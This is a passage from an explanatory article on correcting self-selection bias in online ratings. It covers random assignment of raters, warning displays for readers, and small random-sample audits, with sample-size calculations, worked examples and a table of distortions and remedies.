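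How practical it is to assign items to raters at random depends on what they have to judge. Someone can read a note or compare two chatbot answers in a few minutes, but a review site would have to pay for people's meals to send them to random restaurants. The ratings might not be very useful either, since few readers of steakhouse reviews want vegetarians' opinions of the steak. People may also skip items that don't interest them or rate them carelessly.

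A small set of randomly assigned ratings can be enough to improve predictions based on many volunteered ones, as the Yahoo song data showed, so a platform doesn't have to assign every rating.

Where a platform can't assign items to raters, analysts can get some of the same benefit by comparing items only among people who rated all of them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* did this for notes on the same post. This excluded more than half of its posts, although the remaining posts covered similar topics to the full set. Because the same people rated every note being compared, a note couldn't come out ahead just because its raters were more lenient. But the raters still chose the post, so the result may not hold for contributors who would have ignored it.

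### Warning readers

A platform can also leave the ratings unchanged and tell readers how those ratings might mislead them. In *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions*, Zhu, Lo and colleagues (2022) designed a display for hotel ratings that shows how experienced the reviewers are, how extreme their emotions are and which aspects of the hotel they mention. They first surveyed 206 people about which details would be useful, and refined the design with two visualisation experts and 12 users. They then added it to a simulated booking site with real data and compared people who used different versions. The design significantly increased people's awareness of self-selection and their satisfaction with their decisions.

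Feeling satisfied with a decision doesn't make it a better one, and a vague warning could lead people to distrust an accurate score. A stronger test would use choices with a known right answer. In the quiz experiment, for example, researchers could show the warning to half the participants and see whether that half earned more.

The display also describes only the people who wrote reviews. A line such as "120 of 4,000 buyers rated this product" would show how many buyers did not rate it, though not what they thought. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, such a count helps customers learn a product's quality, which is a reason to include it, but real shoppers would probably find it harder to interpret.

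### Auditing volunteers with a small random sample

A random sample that is too small to replace the volunteers' ratings can still show how far to trust them. The number of answers it needs depends mainly on the size of the error that the platform wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d between the sample and a much larger group of volunteers, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the sample needs about

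n = 7.85 × σ²/d²

answers, where σ is the standard deviation of opinion. If about half of people like the item, σ is 50 percentage points.

| Gap to detect | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 50 |
| 10 | 200 |
| 5 | 800 |
| 2 | 4,900 |

In the earlier example with Meng's identity, the 10,000 volunteers' average was off by half a standard deviation. An audit of only 32 randomly sampled answers would have a good chance of detecting an error that large.

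The platform should first decide how large an error it can accept. It then invites a random sample of the target population, hides the score from them and sends reminders to people who don't answer. It compares the sample's ratings separately with those of early and later volunteers. Everyone should rate the same version of the item, or a change in quality could look like a difference between raters.

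Suppose the platform invites 500 people and gets 400 answers:

| Group | Answers | Like the item | Gap from the random sample | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early volunteers | 200 | 75% | 15 points | 7 to 23 |
| Later volunteers | 2,000 | 66% | 6 points | 1 to 11 |
| Random sample | 400 | 60% | – | – |

If the platform can accept an error of 5 points, it could keep a volunteer score when the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, and correct or withdraw the score when the whole interval lies more than 5 points from zero. If the interval crosses the limit, the platform could collect more random answers. Under this rule, the early score would be corrected or withdrawn, and the later one needs more data.

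The platform should set a maximum sample size in advance, because a gap close to 5 points could otherwise keep the audit going indefinitely. If the question is still open at that limit, the platform should use the random sample's own result. Checking after every answer would also raise the risk of a false alarm, just as repeated checks make a platform more likely to bury a good item.

Depending on the opinions of the 100 people who didn't answer, the share of invited people who like the item could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. The later volunteers' 66% is within that range, so missing answers could explain their whole gap, but the early volunteers' 75% is above it. The hotel survey had nearly a thousand times as many answers as this audit, but its response rate was only about 2%, so the average opinion of all guests could still be almost anything.

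Comparing early and later volunteers also helps the platform choose a remedy. If only the early volunteers differ from the random sample, the platform can wait before it shows or acts on the score. If both groups differ from the sample by about the same amount, waiting won't help, and the platform needs invitations or weights. If only the later volunteers differ, possible causes include copying and selection feedback. To test for copying, the platform can show the score to a random half of the people it invites. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two halves would take about 400 answers from each.

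Auditing every item would be expensive, so a large shop could audit a random selection. Suppose it collects 20 random answers for each of 100 products. If buyers' opinions of a product have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, and the bias varies between products with a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, the shop would know its average bias to within about 0.08 stars. It couldn't correct individual products, because an average of 20 answers can be off by half a star.

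However, the shop could estimate how much the bias varies by checking whether the gaps differ between products more than chance would explain. That variation matters more for rankings than the average bias does, since a bias shared by every product leaves their order unchanged.

Most of these designs address only one or two distortions, so a platform with several problems will need a combination.

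| Distortion | Designs that address it | Main limitation or cost |
|---|---|---|
| People with strong feelings rate more often | Random invitations, reminders to all buyers, incentives | Many people may still not answer |
| Fans or critics buy first | Random assignment | Impractical if trying the product is expensive |
| One group gives too many of the ratings | Quotas, or weights if recruiting is too slow | Raters may not be typical of their group |
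| Later raters copy earlier ones | Hiding the score until each person has rated | Buyers may have seen the score earlier |
| Early scores change who rates next | Random assignment, or a delay before the platform shows or acts on scores | Careless ratings, or slower decisions |
| Volunteers push a weak note over the threshold | Community Notes' random-sample check | Can't rescue a good note |
| Readers take the average at face value | Details about who rated and how many didn't | The score itself stays biased |
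| The size of the bias is unknown | An audit with a random sample | Needs a high response rate |
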